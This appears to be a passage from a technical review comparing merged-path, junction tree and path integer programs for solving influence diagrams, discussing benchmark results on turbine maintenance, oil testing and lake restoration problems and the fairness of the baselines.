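### Which diagrams shrink

The saving depends on how many nodes stay hidden and how many states they have. This table compares the three integer programs on the problems discussed so far and on two from the 2026 experiments. The last column adds up the sizes of all the clusters when the tree follows the order of events:

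| Problem | Paths | Merged combinations | Combinations in clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sensors | 64 | 16 | 54 |
| 10 sensors | 4,194,304 | 1,048,576 | 16,374 |
| pig farm, 7 months | 524,288 | 4,096 | 122 |
| turbine, 5 states per chance node | 17,578,125 | 28,125 | about 377,000 |
| lake, 9 states per continuous quantity | 1,594,323 | 243 | about 44,000 |

With ten sensors, merging divides the number of variables by only four, because the load and the failure are still the only hidden nodes. On the pig farm, the monthly health states are hidden, so merging reduces the number of variables by a much larger factor, but each additional month still multiplies the number of merged variables by four. The junction tree model adds only 20 combinations a month and remains far smaller. In the heart disease problem, the patient's future health is the only hidden node, so merging would halve the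 model at best.

The turbine and lake problems each have many hidden nodes but only two decisions. Terho and colleagues designed the model for problems like these, and they cite published examples from wildlife conservation, shipping and pipeline maintenance. They acknowledge that the number of variables still grows exponentially with the size of the observation set. If decision makers observe every chance node, merging does not reduce the number of variables, and the model differs from the unmerged one only by the extra inequality.

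Building the program still involves every path, because each coefficient is a sum over the paths in its group. This work is simple addition that can be split among several processors, and the program passed to the solver does not include the individual paths.

### Inspecting a turbine

Terho and colleagues compared the merged-path, junction tree and path models on three problems, with 50 random instances of each size. They built the programs with DecisionProgramming.jl and solved them with Gurobi. Each instance had limits of 16 GB of memory and one hour, including the time to build the program.

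The first problem extends the industrial maintenance study by Mancuso and colleagues. A turbine and its sensor wear out with use, measured in fired hours, and the weather also affects the turbine. An operator sees an estimate of each one's condition and decides whether to inspect the sensor, the turbine or neither. A second decision sets the level of maintenance based on the inspection results. Both decisions also depend on the fired hours. Maintenance costs money but raises the flow through the turbine, which determines the revenue.

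With three states for each chance node and Gurobi's default settings, the merged-path model took 2.6 seconds on average, the junction tree model took 42 seconds, and the path model found no solution.

An earlier version of the paper shows how the times grow. The probability tables differ from those in the revision, so the times do too:

| States per chance node | Merged-path model | Junction tree model | Path model |
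|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.3 s | 198 s |
| 3 | 7.5 s | 326 s (44 of 50 solved) | out of memory |
| 4 | 74 s | 371 s (15 of 50 solved) | out of memory |
| 5 | 350 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| 6 | 1,457 s | out of memory | out of memory |

The averages include only the instances that the solver finished, so they make the junction tree model look better than it is at three and four states. With the merged-path model, the solver finished every instance. The merged-path model's advantage in size grows with the number of states, K, because it has 9K⁵ merged variables, while the largest cluster in the junction tree has 3K⁷ combinations.

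In the earlier version, Terho and colleagues drew each row of the probability tables at random and scaled it to add up to 1, so an estimate of the sensor's condition revealed little about its true condition. In the revision, each row has a most likely state, usually the true condition, and the other states become less likely at a rate that depends on the circumstances. For example, an estimate of the turbine's condition is less reliable if the sensor is in poor shape. They disclose that they used the language model Claude Sonnet 5 to help design these tables. With three states, the merged-path model is about 16 times faster than the junction tree model on the more realistic data, compared with about 43 times on the random data.

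The turbine problem is also larger than it needs to be. Fired hours are known at both decisions, so one can solve a separate problem for each level, as with prior risk in the heart disease study. Mancuso and colleagues solved their instances this way. Terho and colleagues put all the levels into one diagram, which makes it K times larger. Splitting the diagram by level would help all three models, and might let the junction tree model solve larger instances within 16 GB.

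After splitting, the instances with three states are easy to solve even without an integer program. Each level of fired hours has 3⁹, or 19,683, inspection rules, and for a fixed rule one can find the best maintenance for each inspection result separately. Checking all the rules at all three levels takes about 43 million additions, which a desktop computer does in a fraction of a second. With five states, each level has 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, inspection rules, which is too many for this approach to be practical. The instances with five and six states are therefore better evidence for the merged-path model.

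### Testing for oil

The second problem has few states per node but a growing number of nodes. An oil company can order between one and eight geological tests and then decides whether to drill. The well can be dry, medium or wet. Each test costs money, and its report gives one of these three states or is missing.

The merged-path model was the fastest at every size in the earlier version, and the difference looks enormous for six tests. But almost all of it comes from building the programs:

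| Model, 6 tests | Total time | Time in the solver |
|---|---|---|
| merged-path | 5.1 s | 2.7 s |
| path | 308 s | 5.9 s |
| junction tree | 1,331 s | 5.4 s |

The solver took about twice as long on the other two models as on the merged-path model. The rest of the difference may depend as much on the software that builds the programs as on the mathematics. A user has to wait for both building and solving, but better code could reduce the building time without changing the models.

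With seven tests, the junction tree model ran out of memory and the path model ran out of time, while the merged-path model took 25 seconds. With eight tests, the merged-path model took 332 seconds in the earlier version, only 56 of them in the solver, but ran out of memory in the revised experiments.

Merging helps less here than in the turbine problem. Only the state of the well and the geology of the site can be hidden, and each has three states, so a merged variable can replace at most nine possible paths, however many tests there are.

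The revised paper also reports that the junction tree model is faster when the company orders the tests one after another and sees each result before deciding on the next. One likely reason is that the number of strategy variables grows, because the rule for each test must cover the results of the earlier ones. Another is that the relaxation can combine plans that order a test with plans that don't, as in the small oil example. The number of merged variables does not explain the change, because the observation set contains the same nodes as before. If the company remembers all the results, the diagram is also soluble, and a suitable junction tree with cuts can then give the exact optimum without branching.

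Neither version requires an integer program. When the company orders all its tests at once, dynamic programming can first find whether drilling is the better choice for each combination of test results (65,536 combinations for eight tests, counting missing results), and then compare the 256 possible sets of tests. The experiment compares the three integer programs with each other, but it does not show that any of them is the best method for this problem.

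### Diluting a polluted lake

The third problem comes from a 1990 study of the restoration of Tuusulanjärvi, a lake in Finland. Farming near the lake reduces its water quality. A manager chooses one of three levels of monitoring, receives a forecast of the water quality, and decides how much clean water to let in. More monitoring makes the forecast more accurate but costs more. The objective is the average of the worst 20% of outcomes.

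With nine states for each continuous quantity, the merged-path model took 1.1 seconds and the junction tree model took 3,080 seconds. This is the largest difference in the revised results that does not involve a failure, and much of it is due to model size. The manager observes only the forecast, not farming, the water quality before and after dilution, or the actual cost of dilution, so one merged variable replaces 9⁴ = 6,561 paths.

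The junction tree model is at a particular disadvantage with this objective, because the formulation by Herrala and colleagues requires one cluster with every node that directly affects total utility. The monitoring level affects the cost, so it has to stay in the tree until the end. One cluster must then contain farming, both measures of water quality, the monitoring level and the amount of clean water, giving 19,683 combinations.

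Part of the difference is again the time spent building the model. In the earlier version's results for eight states, the junction tree model took 1,032 seconds, including 107 in the solver, while the merged-path model took 1.2 seconds, including 1.1 in the solver. The solver alone was still almost 100 times faster with the merged-path model, so this result doesn't depend on the software the way the oil results do.

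In the earlier version, the junction tree model was slightly faster at the smallest size, two states, taking 0.04 seconds against 0.06. The path model took 18 minutes for four states and solved no instance with five or more.

One can also solve the lake problem by fixing the value-at-risk, which turns the objective into an ordinary expected utility. With nine states, there are at most 243 possible total utilities to try. For each of these and each level of monitoring, one picks the best amount of clean water separately for every forecast, which requires calculating 59,049 expected values in total. The integer program would be harder to replace if the manager also had to meet a limit on the whole plan, such as a maximum probability of poor water quality.

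### What finer steps are worth

Most quantities in the turbine and lake problems are continuous. A turbine's condition can be anywhere from 0 to 100, but an influence diagram with tables needs a finite number of states, so the modeler divides the range into intervals. With only two intervals, 0 to 50 and 50 to 100, the maintenance rule has to treat a turbine at 51 the same as one at 99.

Other methods work with continuous quantities directly. Gaussian influence diagrams, which Shachter and Kenley introduced in 1989, do not let decisions affect the probability distributions of these quantities. Methods that approximate the distributions with combinations of exponential functions or use random sampling generally give approximate solutions. Dividing the range into intervals is therefore the usual approach.

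In an earlier version of the paper, Terho and colleagues measured the benefit of dividing each quantity into more intervals. They generated 400 continuous turbine problems and solved each one with two to six intervals per quantity, using simulations to estimate the probability tables. They then applied each strategy to 100,000 simulations of the original continuous problem and calculated its average utility.

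Four intervals improved the average result by 9.2% over two, and six improved it by 11.2%. In the earlier turbine tests, the junction tree model could handle at most four intervals, and it finished fewer than a third of the four-interval instances within the hour. The six-interval strategy is about 1.8% better than the four-interval one, a modest gain for a program with almost eight times as many merged variables, though it could be worth a lot for an expensive turbine.

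The placement of the intervals probably matters as well as their number. Revenue is the cube of the flow, divided by 100, so it rises from about 4,200 at a flow of 75 to 10,000 at 100. With four equal intervals, the top one covers this whole range. The version with six intervals adds boundaries at 62.5 and 87.5, where revenue changes quickly. But Terho and colleagues used the same boundaries for every chance node, including the weather and the fired hours. Choosing boundaries separately for each node might achieve a similar improvement with fewer states, as Hankimaa and colleagues suggested for the heart disease problem.

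The percentages are also relative only to the two-interval strategy, so they do not measure how close the six-interval strategy comes to the best possible strategy for the continuous problem.

### Rivals at less than full strength

Terho and colleagues, who devised the merged-path model, also wrote the software for all three models, and the other two have stronger versions than the ones they describe. They state the path model without the probability cut, which Hankimaa and colleagues included from the start. If the experiments also left out the cut, the path model's relaxation was much looser than it had to be.

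The results for the turbine are consistent with this. The path model ran out of memory at three states, with only 177,147 path variables, although the solver handled more than a million on a desktop computer in the 2019 experiments. The branch and bound search may have used up the memory, since loose bounds leave the solver with many unfinished parts of the search to store.

The junction tree model has its own cuts, which removed 70% to 80% of the gap in tests by Parmentier and colleagues, but the version that Herrala and colleagues present doesn't include them. It also builds the tree from an order that the user supplies instead of searching for a better one, which they say they did for simplicity. In the lake problem, adding the cost of dilution to the tree before the final water quality makes the largest cluster nine times larger than adding it afterwards. The cuts and a better order could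 reduce the almost 3,000-fold difference between the models, though it is hard to see how they could eliminate it.

The experiments include no specialized algorithms. Terho and colleagues observe that such algorithms generally handle only expected utility. That is a good reason to leave them out of the lake experiment, but the turbine and oil problems do maximize expected utility. Multiple policy updating, the exact method of Mauá and colleagues, is the obvious candidate for the turbine, though it might not do well there. It solved none of its own test diagrams when decisions had up to 64 combinations of information states and alternatives, and each turbine decision has 81 even with only three states per chance node. Splitting the problem by fired hours would reduce the 81 to 27.

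The branch-and-bound search of Khaled and colleagues is another candidate. It skips impossible branches and solved random diagrams with a treewidth of up to 27. It seems to be limited by the treewidth of the easier diagram that supplies its bounds, and that treewidth is usually smaller than the original diagram's. Its turbine strategies would need an independent check because there are doubts about its proof for diagrams that are not soluble. Single policy update would not guarantee the best strategy, but timing it would show how quickly a simple search finds a good one.

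Terho and colleagues also say that problems with many decisions, few chance nodes and no repeating structure remain hard for both the merged-path and junction tree models. They suggest looking for further inequalities and for ways to break the program into smaller parts. Nobody yet has a tested rule for predicting which model will be fastest on a new diagram. Counting the merged variables and cluster combinations beforehand is easy and gives a first indication, but the sequential oil tests show that the smaller program is not always faster.
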